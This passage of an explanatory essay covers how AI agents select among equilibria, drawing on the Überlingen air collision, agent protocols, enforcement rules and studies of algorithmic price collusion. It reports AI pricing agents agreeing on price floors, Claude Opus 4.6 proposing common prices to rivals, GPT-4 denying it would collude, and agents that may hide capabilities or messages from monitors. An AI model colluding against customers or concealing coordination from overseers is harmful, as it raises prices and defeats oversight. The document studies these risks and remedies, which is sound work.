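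The advantage of ignorance may not last. A company with far more users than its rivals, or a state with a stronger army, may already have a good idea of which rules would favour it. But an agreement made early can survive after the sides learn who benefits. The side that turns out to get a payoff of 2 still has no reason to leave the agreement on its own, because it would then get 0. But it may use the next release of its system to demand better terms.

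### Torges's toy model

Torges models the choice as a game of Bach or Stravinsky between two developers. Both know about the problem and have the technical means to solve it, and reaching an agreement takes almost no effort or expense. The outcome depends on the order in which they choose.

If one developer chooses first and the other sees the choice, they coordinate, because the follower gets 2 by matching that design and 0 otherwise. In a close race, each may have to fix its design before seeing the other's, and the designs may not match. If one developer can credibly commit to a design in public, the other can see it and match it, although both would like to be the one that commits.

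Developers that release improved versions over time face the same choice repeatedly, which gives each a reason to hold out for the rule it prefers. Suppose ten releases remain and one developer could accept the less favourable rule now, for a payoff of 2 per release. If it refuses once, it loses 2. If the other developer then gives way, the first gains an extra 1 in each of the nine remaining releases. Refusing is worthwhile if the chance that the other gives way is above 2/9, or about 22%. If both developers think their chances are that good, both refuse.

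Torges concludes that coordination is nearly assured only if one developer is clearly ahead, but that developer might become powerful enough not to need an agreement. This conclusion also depends on the developers knowing about the problem. If they don't, they might still adjust successive releases until their systems cooperate, but only if progress is gradual enough for them to learn from early failures. Or they might all buy the same bargaining module from a third party because it works well.

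A regulator could require developers to test each new system with those already in use, so that later developers would have to adapt to earlier ones. Torges warns that this could make developers race to deploy first, because the first system would determine which equilibrium everyone else has to join. Joint training environments or tournaments between laboratories would give developers similar feedback without necessarily rewarding whoever finishes first.

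### One joint system or several compatible ones

Torges tentatively prefers a joint system, especially in a close race. Its parts would not need to bargain with one another, developers would find it harder to back out, and the partners would stop racing each other. But the partners would have to settle their disagreements inside the project, and pooling their resources might speed up AI development.

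Torges suspects that developers will usually prefer building separate systems to building one together. A joint project needs managers, shared finances and ways to monitor the partners, while an agreement on compatible features is largely self-enforcing, because a developer that breaks it alone ends up with a mismatched system. States and companies have built things together to share costs or expertise, such as the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station. But they normally use standards to solve coordination problems, and Torges knows of no case where they merged projects for that reason alone.

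Trivedi and colleagues dispute the argument that one well-aligned system would be safer than many because many systems can race, collude or deadlock. They reply that a single system would still have to deal with people, institutions and other software that react to it. It would also be a single point of failure, because no other system would be there to check it if its alignment were slightly wrong.

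How much this matters depends on whether a sound system can contain a flawed one. Suppose each system independently has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. With two systems, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 19%. Two systems are safer than one if disaster requires both to fail, and more dangerous if one failure is enough. Compatible systems are also not fully independent, because a mistake in their shared rule affects them all.

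### Collision avoidance in aircraft

In aviation, coordination is a safety requirement. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report identity and altitude. At high altitude, TCAS warns the crew about 48 seconds before a possible collision. At about 35 seconds before, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

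Two aircraft on a collision course have two good equilibria: either aircraft can climb while the other descends. According to slides by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, their collision-avoidance units choose between these over a data link. A unit that has received the other's choice takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice. The number can break the tie because every aircraft has a different one and both units can read it, even though it has no bearing on which aircraft should climb.

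On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The collision-avoidance units on both aircraft had worked. The official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
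|---|---|---|
| **21:34:42** | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| **21:34:49** | – | Controller begins instructing the crew to descend |
| **21:34:56** | TCAS advises descent, and the crew complies | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew descends |
| **21:35:03** | Crew continues to descend | Controller repeats the instruction |
| **21:35:10** | TCAS advises a faster descent | Crew continues to descend |
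| **21:35:24** | Crew continues to descend | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the crew continues to descend |
| **21:35:32** | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about either advisory. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after it began, when the radio channel became free, but the controller was dealing with another aircraft and missed the message.

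Either plan would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. Under the TCAS plan, the Boeing would have descended and the Tupolev would have climbed. Under the controller's plan, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The Tupolev had dropped about 1,100 feet when they collided, so it would have passed roughly that far below a level Boeing. They crashed because the Boeing followed the TCAS plan and the Tupolev followed the controller's, so both descended.

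The rules did not make clear which plan took precedence. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. One document from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against such manoeuvres, while another let pilots use their best judgement. A Russian rule added a third plan, in which a pilot who sees another aircraft on the left descends and one who sees it on the right climbs. In this encounter, that rule would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of the TCAS plan. BFU attributes the Tupolev's descent to the controller's instruction, not to this rule.

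The collision had other causes besides the mismatch. The controller was working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict too late, and did not have the usual visual collision warning. The Tupolev's crew had never practised responding to TCAS in a simulator.

Three months after the crash, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after the advisory. In 2004 BFU added that the rules should be "uniform, clear and unambiguous", and that pilots should never manoeuvre against an advisory. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

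Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advisories if one crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. At Überlingen, both descended at almost the same rate, so they stayed too close for a reversal. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, version 7.1 added logic for such a "vertical chase", whether the other aircraft is ignoring its advisory or has no TCAS.

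Aviation therefore had a reliable way to make two units choose matching actions before it had a clear rule for when those actions should take priority over a person's instructions. The same question is harder for developers of AI agents, because they usually want people to be able to overrule an agent at any time. If one principal overrules its agent halfway through a joint manoeuvre, the other agent may continue with a plan that is no longer safe. An override needs to reach both agents or trigger an action that is safe whatever the other agent does.

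The comparison has limits. Neither crew cares much whether it climbs or descends, so TCAS doesn't need a rule for who gets the better outcome. It also handles one kind of encounter with a few possible actions, while general-purpose agents may meet in situations that no standard covers.

### What standards for AI agents settle

Companies have developed several protocols for AI agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets an agent publish a description of its skills and exchange tasks with other agents. The Universal Commerce Protocol is for shopping, as is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed records to show what a user authorised an agent to buy.

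These standards solve the format game, at least for agents that use the same one. They don't determine which outcome the agents reach once they understand each other. Suppose the shopper's agent would pay up to $120 for the boots and the shop's agent would accept $80. Any price in between benefits both sides, and a protocol can carry any of these offers. But if the shopper's agent insists on $90 because it considers that fair, and the shop's agent insists on $110, there is no sale.

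An identity standard could help agents settle choices where either outcome is about equally good. Two agents that both want to edit a file could let the one with the lower identification number go first, much as TCAS uses transponder numbers. This works only if developers can't choose their agents' numbers or register many agents to get favourable ones. A fairer rule could combine both numbers with the date, so that the same agent doesn't always go first.

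Such standards are still incomplete. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) name agent identity standards as one of the missing pieces on which other safety measures depend. They do recommend existing guidance on governing single agents, from Singapore's government, Australia's cybersecurity agency and its Five Eyes intelligence partners, and the security organisation OWASP.

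Reid and colleagues also interviewed companies about how they use agents. As of mid-2026, few had deliberately connected agents across business functions. Agents that served different people mostly interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars or code. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. Companies may therefore have had little reason to write rules for joint behaviour, although consumers' own agents had begun to use their services.

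Some developers' rules cover other companies' agents. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude covers cases where Claude negotiates for one person with an agent that represents another. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it may be suspicious of agents that act with ill intent. These rules help Claude decide whom to trust and obey, but not which of several fair deals to accept.

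Developers' tests can have a similar gap. In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, for example, all three agents in each run used the same Claude model. Outside researchers, including Tewolde and colleagues, have paired models from different companies, but a developer can't assume those results apply to its own latest agent.

### Rules that change the payoffs

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions go beyond standardising messages by monitoring agents while they work and using rewards and penalties to make following the rules the agents' best choice. A public "governance graph" would define who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed.

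In the Stag Hunt, a penalty could select the equilibrium in which both hunters hunt stag. A fine of 2 for hunting hare reduces the value of a hare from 3 to 1, so a hunter needs to be only 25% sure, instead of 75%, that the other will hunt stag before doing the same is worthwhile. A fine above 3 makes stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does. If monitors catch only one hare hunter in four, the fine has to be above 12 to have the same effect.

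Pierucci and colleagues are mainly concerned about agents that deceive their developers or collude with one another, so their proposal must work even if agents try to avoid detection. They warn that capable agents may hide what they can do and behave well only when they believe someone is testing them. An agent that can hide a violation from monitors can also avoid the fine. Reid and colleagues point out that penalties such as dismissal and legal liability don't deter a short-lived agent, and they want an identifiable party to answer for each agent.

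Agents could also enforce rules by refusing to deal with those that break them, but only if they agree on what counts as a breach. Suppose an agent gains 3 by cancelling an order at the last minute, then loses 1 for every partner that refuses to deal with it again. If all ten of its partners regard the cancellation as a breach, it ends up 7 worse off, but if only two do, it ends up 1 better off. A partner that refuses may also lose a profitable deal, so it has little reason to refuse unless it expects others to do the same.

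A public body could solve this by ruling on which conduct counts as a breach. Trivedi and colleagues describe such "digital institutions", citing work by Gillian Hadfield and colleagues (2026). These would classify agents' behaviour quickly enough to keep up with AI, resolve unclear cases and adapt as circumstances change. Partners can benefit from a ruling even if they don't think it ideal, because each then knows what the others are likely to punish. A ruling could also prevent the mistake made by Stastny and colleagues' agents, which punished a partner's attempt at fairness as if it were cheating.

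Making rulings quickly may conflict with making them legitimate. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people accept legal decisions partly because open, neutral procedures let those affected present information and contest the result. A body that issues thousands of rulings an hour can't hold a hearing for each one, but it could apply general rules that people have already debated and allow appeals in important cases.

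### Who chooses, and what happens to outsiders

Governments have an established body for choosing aviation standards, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* describes how ICAO introduced rules for a newer collision avoidance system. ICAO's Council set a date for the amendment to apply, and member states could register their disapproval before it took effect. This process gives governments a common default while letting them object.

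Who can set the rules for AI agents depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A company can set the rules for its own agents, and several companies can accept common rules for a shared platform. On the open internet, no central authority governs every agent, so any rules have to come from several overlapping bodies. In Bach or Stravinsky, whoever writes the platform's rules can decide which side gets 3 and which gets 2, so a platform owner that also runs its own agents has a conflict of interest.

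Developers could choose an equilibrium through an industry group or a standards body such as ISO or IEEE. Torges notes that a permanent forum lets the parties trade concessions across issues, accepting a less favourable rule on one in return for a better rule on another. But competition law may limit what rivals can agree on, a question Torges leaves open. The people whom the agents serve may also have no say in the agreement. Trivedi and colleagues warn that an arrangement coordinates behaviour only while those subject to it accept it, and that people who consider it illegitimate will resist it, work around it or leave.

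Any agreement also needs a rule for dealing with agents that have not joined. The simplest rule is to fall back on an action that is safe with anyone, such as yielding in Chicken. But members average 1.5 per encounter when they take turns with one another, while an outsider that always goes gets 2 from each encounter with a member. Developers would then have a reason to stay out, and if enough of them did, members would spend most of their time yielding.

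Making membership a condition of access removes this advantage. BFU notes that Russia did not require TCAS for domestic flights, but the Tupolev's operator had to install it to fly to Europe. A marketplace could similarly admit only agents that follow its coordination rules, or charge others more than the 0.5 per encounter that they gain by staying out. Both options require a reliable way to identify agents, and both give the marketplace power over developers that object to its rules. Access rules don't cover encounters on the open internet, so members still need a safe fallback there, even if outsiders sometimes exploit it.

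## When coordination harms others

Agents that coordinate well can still do harm, because an equilibrium that suits their principals may be bad for people who have no agent in the game. Price competition is the best-studied case. If sellers' agents settle on a high price, the sellers gain at their customers' expense, so the customers are better off if the agents fail to coordinate.

### Why prices should fall to cost

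Suppose two shops' agents sell the same phone charger, which costs each shop $10. Every day, 100 customers will pay up to $20 for one and another 50 will pay up to $14. They all buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match.

| Price at both shops | Customers who buy | Sellers' total profit | Customers' total gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$10** | 150 | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
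| **$14** | 150 | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| **$20** | 100 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The sellers do best at $20. Compared with a price of $10, they gain $1,000 a day and customers lose $1,200. The $200 difference comes from the 50 people who no longer buy a charger.

But in a single round, $20 is not an equilibrium. Each shop would earn $500, but a shop that cut its price to $19.99 would sell to all 100 customers and earn $999. The shops have the same incentive to undercut each other at every price down to a cent or two above cost. Economists call this game Bertrand competition, and its one-round equilibrium price is the competitive price. If the goods differ, so that some customers stay with the more expensive shop, the competitive price is somewhat above cost.

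Repetition can make high prices stable. Suppose each agent charges $20 until the other undercuts it, and $10 from then on. Undercutting then earns $999 once and nothing afterwards, so it doesn't pay if there is at least an even chance of another round. With eight shops, each earns only $125 a day at $20, so the chance of another round has to be at least about 87.5%. Patient agents can sustain any price between $10 and $20 this way. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated-game theory doesn't predict which of these prices they will reach. The sellers therefore face an equilibrium selection problem, and customers are better off if the sellers don't solve it.

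### Anthropic's pricing game

In 2026 Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

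When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it, since sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price when competition drives prices down to cost. Anthropic does not report how far above cost the matched prices were, so the price floors are stronger evidence of collusion.

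A similar case comes from Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run simulated vending businesses. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common price levels to rival agents. The model later noted to itself that its "pricing coordination worked".

### Programs that learn by trial and error

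Much simpler programs can also reach high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that offered slightly different goods and set prices using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each price, given all the sellers' prices in the previous round. It updated the table after every round and tried random prices less often over time. The programs could not send messages, and nobody told them to collude.

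Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the profit at the competitive price and 100% is the profit of a monopolist that controls all the sellers. Profit reached 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why the programs did not undercut each other, the researchers forced one program in a pair to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it. Calvano and colleagues interpret the second program's response as a learned punishment. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, priced close to the competitive level.

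Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices with 1,024 pairs of programs but reject the explanation that the threat of punishment sustains them. They stopped the programs from learning and tested how they responded to forced price changes. A price rise usually led to the same drop and recovery as a price cut, which is odd if the drop is a punishment for undercutting. Like Calvano and colleagues, they found that a one-round cut was usually unprofitable, in their case for 92% of pairs. But the best possible deviation, which could last longer than one round, would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stayed high because neither program tried that deviation.

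The programs also coordinated only with the partner they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Hanabi agents with private codes fail with new partners in much the same way. Calvano and colleagues had seen profits collapse similarly when they re-paired programs that could still learn, but those profits then partly recovered.

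Slow learning is another reason to doubt that such programs threaten real markets. In a typical setting, a pair took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be 97 years at one price change an hour. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster, though only in some runs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices, and cites research in which enough random experimentation prevented collusion.

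### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention retaliation or price wars.

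Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions. They repeated the importance of profit in the first and pointed out in the second that a lower price usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but they were higher with the first. In February 2026, the researchers tested the first version again with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. On Calvano and colleagues' scale, the agents' profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

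The researchers also reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 0.04 more on average, while a sentence about undercutting made it charge about 0.04 less. Concern about price wars therefore raises prices, but the small effect suggests it is only part of the explanation.

Later experiments show that the result depends on who the sellers are and how they work. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the number of sellers, their patience and what they could see.

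| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **One patient agent and one short-sighted agent** | 10% |
| **Two agents, one with less data on past prices** | 7% |
| **A larger and a smaller model, both patient** | 21% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

High prices were harder to sustain when agents differed in patience or data, but not when they differed in model size, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Five agents that could not talk to each other stayed close to the competitive price, whereas Anthropic's agents agreed on price floors once they had a private channel. The two experiments used different models and markets, but the contrast suggests communication may matter most when there are many sellers.

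In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' test with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version of the instructions and 29% with the second.

Bichler and colleagues tested the harder case of identical goods, where most standard learning algorithms ended up pricing near cost. Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every round and saw a full history, including their rival's prices. Their prices moved towards cost when they worked from a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds. So an inspector who knows only the model and its instructions can't predict the price.

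There is less evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite research on petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors used them.

### Tools that also help sellers

Most tools that help agents reach a good equilibrium can also help sellers coordinate on a high price. Agents can propose a price floor in a message as easily as a data format. A public list of prices is a shared signal, and matching the lowest price on it is a simple convention. After its agents overloaded a job queue by all making the same choice, Anthropic suggested giving agents a central forum to agree on best practices. Anthropic's pricing agents used their private channel in much the same way.

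Agents that care about each other's profits can still hurt customers. Suppose each shop's agent gives equal weight to its own profit and the other shop's, like the prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt. When both shops charge $20, each agent values the outcome at $500. If one agent undercut the other, its shop would earn $999 and the other shop nothing, which it would value at $499.50. Neither agent has a reason to undercut, so $20 becomes an equilibrium even in a single round.

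Agents that work well with strangers could remove another protection against collusion. The Q-learning programs' high prices mostly disappeared when the programs were paired with new partners, but agents trained to coordinate with anyone might keep prices high.

Shared signals are less useful to sellers in a single round. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that, with identical goods, no correlated equilibrium gives a seller more than the margin from one price step. A mediator that only gives advice therefore cannot keep prices high unless the sellers expect to meet again. One that sets prices for every seller who delegates to it could keep them high even in a single round, for example by charging $20 if all sellers delegate and $10 otherwise.

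### Telling useful coordination from collusion

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call the difficulty of telling harmful coordination from beneficial cooperation the boundary problem. If overseers punish every form of coordination, agents may stop cooperating in ways that benefit everyone. One test is whether the coordination leaves outsiders better or worse off than they would be without it. Robotaxis that take turns pass this test because they keep the street clear for everyone else, but price floors fail it.

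Researchers have tested several remedies for high prices, though only in simulations.

| Remedy | Who tested or reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Warn agents in their instructions** | Garra | Prices fell but did not always reach the competitive level |
| **Charge sellers for the expected harm to customers** | Garra | Prices came close to the competitive level |
| **Add another active seller at random times** | Garra | Prices fell below the competitive level |
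| **Give one seller less data on past prices** | Keppo and colleagues | The price increase fell from 22% to 7% |
| **Penalise Q-learning programs that price above the market average** | Idowu and colleagues, citing Chica and colleagues | Collusion nearly disappeared when the penalty was large |

Warnings are the easiest remedy, but in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that they were often not enough when collusion still benefited the agents. A shop owner can't rely on a model's own assurance either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

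Open channels let overseers read what agents agree to. In Anthropic's game, they would have exposed the price floors, which the agents stated plainly. But agents can also coordinate through prices alone, which leaves no agreement to read, and Idowu and colleagues cite research in which language models hid messages in ordinary text. Openness can also help rivals coordinate if they can see the information too. In a case against container shipping companies, the European Commission made them stop announcing price rises that they were not bound to carry out, because the announcements could serve as signals. The safest channel may therefore be one that overseers can read in full but that doesn't show sellers one another's pricing plans.

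A welfare measure that counts outsiders works only if it affects what agents earn. Charging sellers for the expected harm to customers does this. In the charger example, a shop that sells at $20 would owe its 50 customers $10 each, which cancels its $500 profit. The amount owed must be higher if some cases go undetected. Garra chose this approach because of a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel settles on, but fixed fines do not.

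Someone must still estimate the competitive price, which is much harder in a real market than in a simulation. The choice of welfare function also matters. In the charger example, the sum of all gains is the same at $10 and $14, so a regulator that looks only at the sum would not object to $14, even though customers would gain only half as much as at $10.

Limits on what agents may agree on would let them settle data formats or who goes first, but not prices or which seller serves which customers. Such limits fit existing law, which normally targets explicit agreements. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for running a cartel. Calvano and colleagues point out that this approach does not cover high prices that arise without an agreement. The closest evidence from AI agents is Anthropic's test without a channel, in which agents still matched prices without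 the means to agree.

Competition and variety among sellers are some of the best-supported remedies. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012, then launched low-cost brands of their own. Different pricing algorithms may also protect shoppers, but variety is the wrong remedy where outsiders benefit from coordination. Robotaxis, for example, would be more dangerous if they followed different rules for who goes first.

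### Stuck with a poor convention

Coordination can also harm the agents themselves by keeping them on one convention when they would prefer another. Suppose everyone uses data format A, which is worth 1 to each agent per encounter, and someone invents format B, which is worth 1.5. Agents whose formats differ gain nothing. If agents meet at random, an agent benefits from switching only once more than 40% of the others have switched, so the population can stay with A indefinitely.

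Even so, a poor convention can be much better than none. If every agent picked a format at random, half the encounters would fail and the average payoff would be about 0.63, compared with 1 when everyone uses A.

Agents also lose payoff if they change conventions one by one. If the share of agents that use B rises steadily from 0 to 100% over 100 rounds, the average payoff during the change is about 0.83. The agents then need another 33 rounds with B to make up what they lost. If they lost 10 in each mismatch, as they do in a crash in Chicken, they would need about 700. When a mismatch is dangerous, it can therefore make sense to keep a mediocre rule for a long time and then change it everywhere at once.

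Agents may not abandon a bad convention on their own. Huang and colleagues found that agents often kept following outdated instructions instead of asking for new ones. In pricing games, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting. When agents can return to an established pattern after a disturbance, bad conventions become stable as well as good ones.

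### Building in a way to revise

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society selects and reselects equilibria, rather than as arrival at a particular one. They argue that participants adapt to any set of incentives, so institutions stop working unless they update their rules. They also warn against waiting for clear evidence of harm, because by then people may depend on the technology and find it hard to change.

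Agents can change data formats with almost no disruption. They first learn to accept format B alongside A, switch to B once all of them can use both, and later drop A, so no sale fails during the change. A rule about who goes first is harder to change, because a car can't both go and yield. Cars could signal which version of the rule they follow and yield if the versions differ, or they could all change on a fixed date, as aviation does with its international rules. No comparable test has yet shown how well scheduled revision works for AI agents.

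If a convention is too easy to change, agents can no longer be sure which rule their partners follow, which is the problem it was meant to solve. A small committed group might also overturn a useful convention, and in games like Bach or Stravinsky every review gives the less favoured side a chance to hold out for better terms. These risks are a reason to specify in advance who can propose a change, what evidence they need and when the change takes effect, and to keep the old rule in force until then. Customers and other outsiders should also be able to ask for a review, because sellers who profit from a convention have no reason to ask for one.
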